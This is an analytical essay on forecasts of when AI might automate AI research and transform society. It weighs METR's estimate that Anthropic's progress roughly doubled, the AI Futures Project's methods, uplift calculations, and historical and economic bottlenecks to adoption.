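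Their example is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show when the bend will come or provide a basis for the 10% figure. As titotal argued, much of the forecast depended on this choice, though the authors were right that a steady line can't continue until AI matches people on tasks of any length.

The choice between a constant and a shrinking doubling time still mattered a year later. In the AI Futures Project's forecast of April 2026, Kokotajlo's inputs for automated programming were a four-month doubling time and a target of one year at 80% success. The best models had then reached about 1.5 hours. With a constant doubling time, these inputs give October 2029. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, they give mid-2028, which is more than a year earlier and matches his median. The match is partly luck, because his model by then was more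 complicated than this calculation.

### The November 2026 forecast, method by method

Lifland and colleagues based their latest forecast mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed. If progress was 1.9 times as fast, the extra speed was 0.9, and AI contributed 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7. Adding this to the original speed of 1 gives the 1.7 used in the forecast.

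If that estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers far more than the number suggests. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more for a doubling of overall progress:

1. AI improves through more computing power for training and through better software. If the two used to contribute equally and computing grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
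2. Better software requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so by four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months, keeping up the same pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's employees informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and employees may exaggerate. She calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding.

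The AI Futures Project used six methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about which experiments to run keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that employees report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over more of Anthropic's research tasks, as in a graph the company published | Late 2027 |
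| Uplift per ECI point | Each point on the index adds more to researchers' productivity than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | AI that improves its own software can set off an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The group's full model, limited to simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Two of the methods each give two dates because an input is uncertain. The date from research taste depends on whether the calculation uses a range of values for its inputs or a single best guess. The date from uplift per ECI point is December 2027 if employees' reports are accurate, and July if the whole speed-up from AI came in the past year.

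The labour method works much like the formula for the time horizon, but the quantity that doubles is the uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means AI gives no help. In August, Kokotajlo used this method to predict when AI would automate a company's programming. He estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that it would have to make them 20 times as fast, and that the uplift minus one doubled every five months. That quantity would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

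The employee surveys implied an earlier date. Reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. At that rate, the 21 months would shrink to eight. Kokotajlo used a slower rate because one unusually good model had raised the figures and because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower. This was a sensible judgement, but it made the date about a year later.

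The earliest date in the table comes from the most elaborate method. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how fast AI automates programming and research and how much that speeds up progress. The group runs it many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. In November, the group kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by that month. In half of those runs, an SAR arrived by February 2027.

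Very few runs pass this filter, because such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance in the model even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group. If the model has the wrong structure, the surviving runs may match METR's estimate only because their inputs are extreme, and their later dates would mean little. February 2027 is two months away, so readers can soon check this date.

The surviving runs also assume that AI is already good at choosing experiments. In the typical run, AI's research taste matched that of a median researcher at the company in September 2026. The evidence on this is mixed. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. But in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a recent Claude model matched human experts on research judgement in tasks whose answers a computer can check.

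When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates for an SAR moved later. This happened because most of the runs that reached 1.7 had been rising even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but this agreement is weaker than it looks because several methods use figures from Anthropic or its employees. An error in those figures would affect all of those methods. The simple extrapolations of research taste, labour uplift and automation levels also don't allow for automation speeding up progress any further. If that feedback is strong, an SAR could arrive before the dates they give.

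The AI Futures Project has shown how much this feedback matters. When it replaced the *AI 2027* model in December 2025, its forecast for full automation of programming moved three to five years later. A large part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the programming. METR's study suggests that the earlier assumption of a larger speedup may have been more accurate.

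### Whether the loop accelerates or fades

Better AI can speed up research without starting an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may take more work than the last. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software doubles the research effort available for the next one. If the next doubling needs 1.8 times as much effort as the last, it takes 10% less time, and progress accelerates as on the curve that reaches infinity. If it needs 2.2 times as much effort, it takes 10% more time, and progress slows.

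Davidson (2026) asks in *Updates from METR report* which is more likely if the supply of computing power stays fixed. He divides the loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The loop accelerates only if the three effects together outweigh the growing difficulty.

Davidson changed his mind most about how much improvements in AI increase the labour it provides. He now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed. A moderate rise in Anthropic's index scores seems to have come with a large rise in the research labour that AI can do.

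The next stage is less certain, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Some economists think a shortage of one input can cancel out almost any increase in the other. Davidson argues that METR's study rules out the extreme version of this view, since AI labour roughly doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in computing power. But a shortage of computing power could still become serious later. Some improvements may also work only in very large training runs, in which case researchers with a fixed supply of computing power would never find them.

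Tadepalli disputes part of that reasoning. METR found that faster growth in the computing power used for training explained little of the speed-up, but Tadepalli thinks extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If so, the speed-up is weaker evidence that labour alone is enough, and an SAR might soon run short of experiments.

Davidson also thinks that research effort produces slightly more improvement than he had expected. Some of the recent gains came because reinforcement learning made progress easier, rather than because companies put more work in. If a sceptic credits less of the recent speed-up to AI's labour, more of it must come from research being easier than people thought, unless the inputs grew in some other way. Either explanation, AI's labour or easier research, strengthens part of the loop.

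Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research much sooner than he had expected, but that an intelligence explosion "could go either way". He is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is already more than people can handle. If automation came at once, that rate would fit four to six years of ordinary progress into the two-year window. It would not produce superintelligence within months unless superintelligence is only a few years away at the ordinary pace.

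### The assumptions that move the date most

The simple formula lets readers compare assumptions in months. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours, a target of one work-year and a constant doubling time of four months, which together give 28 months.

| Assumption | Alternative | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks to count | Real work at OpenAI, with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes | 25 months later |
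| Doubling time | Seven months | 21 months later |
| Horizon that AI needs | One month of work | 14 months earlier |
| Shape of the curve | Each doubling takes 10% longer | 10 months later |
| Shape of the curve | Each doubling takes 10% less time | 7 months earlier |
| Present horizon | 2.3 times higher or lower | 5 months earlier or later |

Small differences in the assumptions can together move the date by years. With a four-month doubling time, a target of one month of work and doublings that get shorter, the answer is 12 months. With a seven-month doubling time, a target of one work-year and doublings that get longer, it is 66 months. A reasonable person could defend either set of choices, and both start from the same 16 hours. Given this kind of sensitivity, Mowshowitz thinks people should prepare for superintelligence in 2027, but that a plan that fails if it comes later is also a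 bad plan.

The forecasts based on METR's study don't require an estimate of what time horizon AI needs, but they depend heavily on how fast Anthropic is now progressing and how much of the increase in speed is due to AI. METR would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old rate. If AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.6. The AI Futures Project assumed the lower figure for May, and the higher one is well above the figure behind its forecast of an SAR in 2027.

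## Test the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The AI Futures Project's November forecast depends more on METR's study of Anthropic than on any other evidence. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 is a serious possibility if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at a leading company, but a much smaller effect would remove most of the reason for moving the date earlier. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the study fully, and figures from OpenAI and Google suggest a smaller effect.

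### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published the study on 5 November 2026. Its staff had worked on it for eleven weeks, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. They relied instead on records and interviews.

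Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of assumptions and models matters more. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test tasks are, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

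METR gives two possible reasons for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 is probably the misleading figure. Which figure is used matters a great deal for the forecast, because with an overall figure of 1.4, AI alone would make progress only 1.3 times as fast, instead of the 1.7 times that the AI Futures Project assumes.

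The unreleased models strengthen the case that something lasting has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also rules out an explanation that the public models alone leave open, that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then went back to its old pace. However, Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, so the comparison may overstate the speed-up.

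The 80% figure is a guess that METR calls very uncertain. METR is confident that the speedup did not come from Anthropic increasing its training compute faster than before. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the extra speed by October 2026. Anthropic employees disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

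AI was also still mainly helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Why outsiders cannot check the result

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods are improving, other key measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need this evidence to test the 80% figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports the finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop the work from speeding up further over the next year, and the missing evidence matters for that finding too.

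Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the information could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a list of the methods that worked would be useful to a competitor. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check.

Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it can publish. That may be true, but the hidden evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

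There are also some reasons to question the study's independence. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed all of this and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It is hard to say which way these pressures would push the estimate, because Anthropic does not obviously gain from a high one. Under the company's safety policy, a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI counts as a warning threshold.

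Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it put the central estimate just below two, though it thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the figures in that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed the threshold. Cotra reports that by early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That statement makes it unlikely that METR misread Anthropic's data, but it is not a second measurement, because both organisations used much of the same evidence.

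### From double the progress to ten times the labour

A formula by Ryan Greenblatt, which people on both sides of the dispute use, makes it possible to check Cotra's estimate that doubling overall progress takes a labour uplift of about ten. It comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

> overall progress = ⅔ × (labour^0.55 × experiments^0.45) + ⅓

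"Labour" is the uplift, or how many times faster people do their work with AI than without it. "Experiments" is the computing power for testing ideas, where 1 means that it grows no faster than it used to. The formula assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from better software and one-third from larger training runs. The calculation for a doubling goes as follows:

1. Training runs grow at their old rate, so they still contribute ⅓. For the total to reach 2, software must contribute 1⅔ instead of ⅔, which means it must improve 2.5 times as fast.
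2. Computing power for experiments also grows at its old rate, so labour has to produce the whole increase. Labour^0.55 must equal 2.5.
3. An uplift of about 5.3 satisfies this.

This falls within Cotra's initial range of four to nine. She raises her figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the required uplift would keep rising for the same reason. Companies used to make up for harder problems by hiring more people and buying more chips. Hiring has not sped up to match faster progress, so AI has to provide the difference.

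An uplift of ten is much more than having ten times as many employees, because employees need to coordinate and often wait for one another. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research that much by hiring, however many people it added.

The exact number depends heavily on the exponents, which nobody has measured well. Redwood Research considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for experiments somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. Doubling progress takes an uplift of only 3.7 with the first pair, but 21 with the second. In all three versions, if AI has doubled progress without help from anything else, it has made researchers several times as productive.

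### More computing power for experiments

The calculation assumes that Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli doubts that assumption. A company whose researchers suddenly had more ideas to test would want to give them more chips, and he thinks it would be "crazy" for Anthropic not to.

In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the computing power for experiments compared with its old trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast even if AI gives no extra help. It also means that an uplift of 3, rather than 5.3, is enough to double the pace of progress. If computing power rises in step with the uplift, 2.5 is enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up once the extra computing power is included.

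Cotra's side could reply that AI still deserves the credit for the past year's progress, since Anthropic would have had no reason to buy the extra chips if AI had not made its researchers faster. That is a fair reply, but a shortage of chips could still slow progress over the next two years.

Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether Tadepalli is right. OpenAI's experience is consistent with his argument. It ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown a great deal.

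### How much faster researchers really work

The most dramatic evidence of a large speedup is also the weakest. The report that AI makes Anthropic's staff about 12 times as fast comes from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, in which people voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment in 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes this partly to the programmers' inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff do not share. But in May, METR (2026) judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be poor evidence because it was small, its wording could affect the answers, and similar surveys had produced unreliable results.

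Tadepalli adds that the wording of the question can affect the answer. Someone who says "12 times as productive" might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive". He wrote his first review of METR's study in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. That is a fivefold gain on one task, but he doesn't believe AI makes all his work five times as fast.

A better question is what people would give up to keep AI. Tadepalli uses it to cast doubt on claims of a large speedup. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

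OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to use the best models instead of GPT-5.2, an older one. The first answer gives an uplift like this:

1. Keeping 70% of the computing power reduces research output to 0.7^0.45, or 85% of its old level.
2. To make up for this, the better model must raise output by a factor of 1/0.85, or about 1.17.
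3. In Greenblatt's formula, that takes a labour uplift of about 1.3.

The answer about people gives nearly the same figure. On Tadepalli's numbers, a team needs about 49 times as many people, or seven squared, to match one whose members work seven times as fast. A team that loses 40% of its people was 1.67 times as large before the loss, and the square root of 1.67 is also about 1.3.

This is probably the best question anyone has asked, but 1.3 underestimates AI's total effect because it measures the gain over GPT-5.2, which already helped researchers. If GPT-5.2 made them 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, the total speedup would be about twofold. The figure also describes the median researcher at a different company, and Anthropic may use AI better.

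Kwa uses a third kind of evidence, the amount of code. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. If researchers used to spend half their time programming, and programming and their other work matter equally, their output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This estimate changes little if the two kinds of work are harder or easier to substitute for each other.

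However, more code may not mean more research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. AI often uses more lines than a person would to do the same job. People also use it to make things they would never have bothered with otherwise, and Kwa gives the example of a colleague's viewer for the links between tasks in a project. After allowing for problems like these, he settles on a factor of about 2.5, but some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. His estimate covers only programming help, and newer models have come out since.

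The table applies Greenblatt's formula to each figure, assuming no extra computing power. It leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would reduce the larger effects.

| Evidence | Labour uplift | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | 12 | 2.9 times as fast |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 1.8 times |
| Kwa's estimate from the amount of code, spring 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 times |
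| OpenAI's survey, as Tadepalli interprets it | 1.3 | 1.1 times |

The AI Futures Project assumes that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which would require an uplift of about 3.7. Anthropic's employees report a much larger uplift, and OpenAI's survey implies a much smaller one. If AI makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, as the figure based on all developers suggests, an uplift of two would be enough. AI could easily have doubled researchers' productivity, but a poll isn't strong enough evidence for an uplift of ten.

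### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI has released more data about its own research than Anthropic has, in two papers published in September and November 2026. The September paper, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, reports that in mid-August, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. One support team has stopped holding its advice sessions because so few researchers now need human help with broken experiments. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* followed in November.

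These figures measure activity more than progress. OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will become the new bottlenecks. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. In the six months before the post, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Even so, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, nine months before the two-year window ends.

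The agents' abilities were uneven in the November data. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models.

Naam's ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google compare real work at each company with the best AI anywhere, which the companies were not using. In a fairer comparison that uses the same models on both sides, the time horizon that benchmarks predict at 80% success is still 33 times what OpenAI found in real work and 41 times what Google found.

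Naam's critics have three main objections. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which he used to estimate the benchmark horizons, may be the wrong measure. That could change the ratio, but the conversion would have to be very wrong to remove the gap, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at four months per doubling.

The objection that some real tasks were impossible is more serious, because it affects a horizon measured at 80% success much more than one measured at 50%. At 50%, the agents' horizon would be hours instead of minutes, since they complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. Benchmark horizons are also longer at 50%, so a gap between benchmarks and real tasks would remain, but the 12 minutes that Naam gives for OpenAI understates how useful the agents are.

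The critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, in which case those companies' data would have little bearing on METR's finding. Tadepalli offers evidence against such a lead. Google DeepMind's new Gemini models caught up with the leaders on many tests this autumn, yet the company's figures on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. If AI's help now decided who leads, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. He concedes that Anthropic may still have much better models that it has not released.

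For a deadline, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If AI is always 33 times worse at real work than at benchmarks, its real abilities still double as often, and the date moves later by a fixed number of months. Naam finds that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Slower growth would be a more serious problem for a two-year claim, but four months is a short record. OpenAI's researchers were also giving their agents more complex tasks over the year, which could have held down the success rate even as the agents improved.

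METR and Naam could both be mostly right. METR measured how much faster AI is improving at well-specified tasks, and Naam measured how far AI still is from doing ordinary research reliably. A company's AI could improve quickly at well-specified tasks while people continued to do much of the ordinary research.

### From AI research to everything else

METR's result supports the first part of the two-year claim, that AI is speeding up AI development. To become better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI), AI must still take over AI research completely and then become just as good at everything else.

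The first of these steps requires judgement about which problems to work on and which results to believe, and AI had done little of that by the summer. Anthropic wrote in April 2026, when its estimate of the speed-up was much lower, that AI was helping with "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Neither the index nor the amount of code measures judgement well.

METR's study contains no direct evidence about the second step. The AI Futures Project expects this step to be short because it treats building TED-AI as another research problem, one that a company with an SAR could assign to thousands of tireless researchers.

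People who expect a long gap think AI research is unusually easy for AI to learn. A company can run an experiment, get a score within hours, and train its models on the result. A diplomat or the head of a hospital may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, and nobody records most of what went into it. If AI needs this kind of experience, better researchers inside an AI company can't produce it quickly. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to argue for it.

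METR's result could still affect the length of the gap, because faster research would shorten whatever part of it depends on research. Suppose that going from an SAR to TED-AI would take two years of research at the old pace, then two years of gathering experience in other fields. If an SAR made research ten times as fast, the research would take about ten weeks, but gathering experience would still take two years. Even an SAR that arrived tomorrow would produce TED-AI only after the window had closed. If all four years were research, the same speedup would cut the gap to less than five months.

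The evidence so far is too mixed to tell which of these cases is right. Models trained heavily on mathematics and programming have also become better at other work, which favours a short gap. But OpenAI's success rates differ widely, even among technical tasks in a single company, which favours a longer one.

### Data that would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts that Anthropic already has or could collect in a few weeks:

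- **Computing power for experiments, by quarter since 2024.** If it stayed on its old trend, Tadepalli's main alternative explanation fails. If it more than doubled compared with that trend, METR's 80% is probably too high.
- **What researchers would give up to keep AI.** Anthropic's staff could answer OpenAI's question, but with no AI as the comparison. An independent organisation should ask it, and Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about what uplift means than from a random sample.
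- **Success rates on real tasks, by length and by month.** Naam asks Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has. The figures should separate failed tasks from impossible ones and show how often people stepped in.
- **How researchers spend their time.** Kwa thinks that this, together with a measure of useful code instead of lines of code, would make his estimate much more precise.
- **Progress on work that is hard to check.** If each new model improves as quickly at management, negotiation and laboratory science as at programming, the gap between an SAR and TED-AI is probably short.

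An experiment that randomly assigned researchers to work without AI would be more convincing than any of these, but METR has found that programmers are now too unwilling to give it up. Some of the data could also help competitors, as Anthropic says. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress use its legal powers to make Anthropic hand over the full report, which would partly avoid this problem.

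## Check the step from capable AI to a changed society

Suppose the capability forecasts are right. A company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) at the end of 2027, and six months later it has AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the roughly six months left in the two-year window, employers, courts, hospitals and builders would have to start working very differently, or AI would have to change society before they adapted.

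### Forty-five years to electrify the factory

In 1990, many economists wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. According to the history website HNN, the economic historian Paul David pointed them to the history of the electric dynamo. American factories took almost half a century to switch from steam to electricity.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1881 | Thomas Edison builds generating stations in New York and London |
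| About 1884 | Electric motors begin to drive factory machinery |
| 1900 | Motors supply less than 5% of the power that drives machinery in American factories |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

The dates up to 1900 come from the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* and Devine (1983). The later figures and the best explanation of the delay come from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

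Electricity was slow to change factories partly because of its price, which fell sharply only after about 1914, when large power stations overtook the small generators inside factories. But the layout of the factories mattered more. In a steam factory, one big engine turned shafts and belts on several floors, and the machines had to stand near the shafts. At first, many owners added electric motors to turn the old shafts. Most of the benefit came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then put up light, single-storey factories with the machines in the order of the work, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. Until the 1920s, it rarely paid to replace a steam factory that still worked.

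Once owners rebuilt, the gains were large. Productivity in American manufacturing (output compared with the labour and capital used) had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Even so, productivity in the whole private economy rose by only about 22% over those ten years. The growth test in the December 2028 question requires output per person, a slightly different measure, to rise by 15% in one year.

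David was broadly right about computers too. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, though only for about a decade. Rinehart (2026) applied the same history to AI in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee in June. An office that adds a chatbot to its old procedures is much like a factory that attached an electric motor to its old shafts.

### Law, liability, physical work and energy

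In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread in much the same way. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest effects will take decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

They divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn the methods into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and organisations and laws then change to make good use of them. A laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up only the first. Narayanan explained in a conversation published by O'Reilly that the later stages depend on how fast people can change their behaviour and companies can find new ways of doing business.

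Some of the limits are legal. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions bans on legal advice from AI, resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI finds the drug. Governments can shorten such steps, but they are slow to do so even in an emergency. In late 2020, when Covid was killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. One possible reason, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), is that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

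Liability slows adoption even where the law allows it. Patients can sue a hospital over a wrong diagnosis whether a doctor or a program made it, so managers want a person to check what the program produces. The work then goes only as fast as that person can check it. Insurers also base their prices on past claims, which don't exist for an AI system released last month.

Physical work is a larger obstacle. Manufacturing, mining and construction employ about a quarter of the world's workers, and farming, transport and nursing employ many more. AI can't do most of these jobs without good robots, and robots take a long time to test. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any person after three hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which engineers have tested on real roads for many years.

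AI also needs electricity and buildings. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion and that American companies will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, four years after the two-year window closes. He considers power, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to the expansion as better models and chips. More efficient models could do more work with the existing supply. Energy is therefore more likely to limit how much work a very capable AI could do in 2028 than to prevent it from existing.

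### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

If half of all work becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes only 1.8 times faster. Take a job of 100 hours in which AI speeds up 50. Those 50 hours shrink to 5 and the other 50 stay the same, so the job takes 55 hours, and 100 ÷ 55 is about 1.8. If AI did its half instantly, the job would still take 50 hours, so it can never go more than twice as fast. The general formula is:

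> speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not sped up + share sped up ÷ factor)

Economists use the same idea in weak-link growth models, where the tasks that improve least limit total output. How much they limit it depends on whether people can replace work that improves slowly with more of the work that improves quickly. The table shows an economy's total output after half its work becomes ten times as productive, starting from an output of 1.

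| Can fast work replace slow work? | Fast half 10 times as productive | Fast half without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 |
| With difficulty | 1.8 | 2 |
| Fairly easily | 3.2 | No limit |
| Perfectly | 5.5 | No limit |

The rows correspond to what economists call an elasticity of substitution of 0, 0.5, 1 and infinity. In the top row, a hospital whose paperwork suddenly takes no time treats no more patients, because it still has the same number of nurses. The second row gives the same result as the 100-hour job. Greenblatt's formula for AI research belongs in the third row, so in his formula a large enough labour uplift can make up for any shortage of computing power. Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is about which row describes the economy.

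Weak links also matter more as everything else improves. In the 100-hour job, the slow half takes up 50% of the time at first and 91% after the other half speeds up. Similarly, American farms became so productive that they now account for less than 1% of the country's output, while industries whose productivity grew more slowly make up more of the economy.

This arithmetic is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon make the economy ten times as large, but it doesn't rule out meeting the growth test, because a 15% rise takes much less. If AI made a seventh of all work ten times as fast within a year, and the people it freed found other work just as useful, output would rise by about 15%. If AI only doubled the speed, it would have to affect a little over a quarter of all work for the same rise. Either would be difficult in one year, because dismissed office workers can't all become useful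 electricians or nurses in a few months, and part of the gain is lost until they find new work.

### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

AI reaches people through phones, computers and internet connections they already have, whereas electricity needed new wires, motors and buildings. More than a billion people are using AI four years after ChatGPT came out, and an improved model can reach all of them within days.

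AI could also do much of the work of adopting itself, which is the best reply to David's history. Factories took decades to reorganise, and electric motors couldn't help with that. A company that wants to automate its invoicing today may have to pay programmers and consultants to study its procedures, connect its old systems and train its staff. Sufficiently capable AI could do most of this in a few days. It would still need permission from managers, and sometimes from regulators or unions, but it could make a convincing case by showing them the savings first.

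New companies don't have to reorganise. A firm with five employees and thousands of AI agents could start with procedures that suit AI and take customers from older competitors. Businesses that buy software or accounting services online could switch to the new firm quickly. Hospitals, builders and government offices would take longer to replace, even with a better competitor.

These arguments make a repeat of the 45-year delay unlikely. They support a change over a few years much better than one over a few months, because most of them concern office work and describe changes that still require many people to make decisions.

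### A century in a decade

MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who study the long-term effects of AI, make a stronger case for speed. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason as follows:

1. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's grows many times over.
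2. After AI matches human researchers, its total research effort could keep growing fivefold a year on cautious assumptions, or 25-fold if AI also speeds up its own improvement. Fivefold growth for ten years multiplies the effort by about ten million.
3. Extra researchers duplicate some of one another's work, and problems get harder as the easy ones run out. Even so, a century of progress in a decade would take an increase of only about 600-fold.
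4. Experiments, equipment and drug trials would slow things down. To allow for this, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million.

Robots could extend the speed-up to physical production. If a $100,000 robot worked almost around the clock, it could replace five workers earning $50,000 a year each and pay for itself in less than six months. Robots could then build more robots and the factories that make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output might eventually double every few years, or even every few months.

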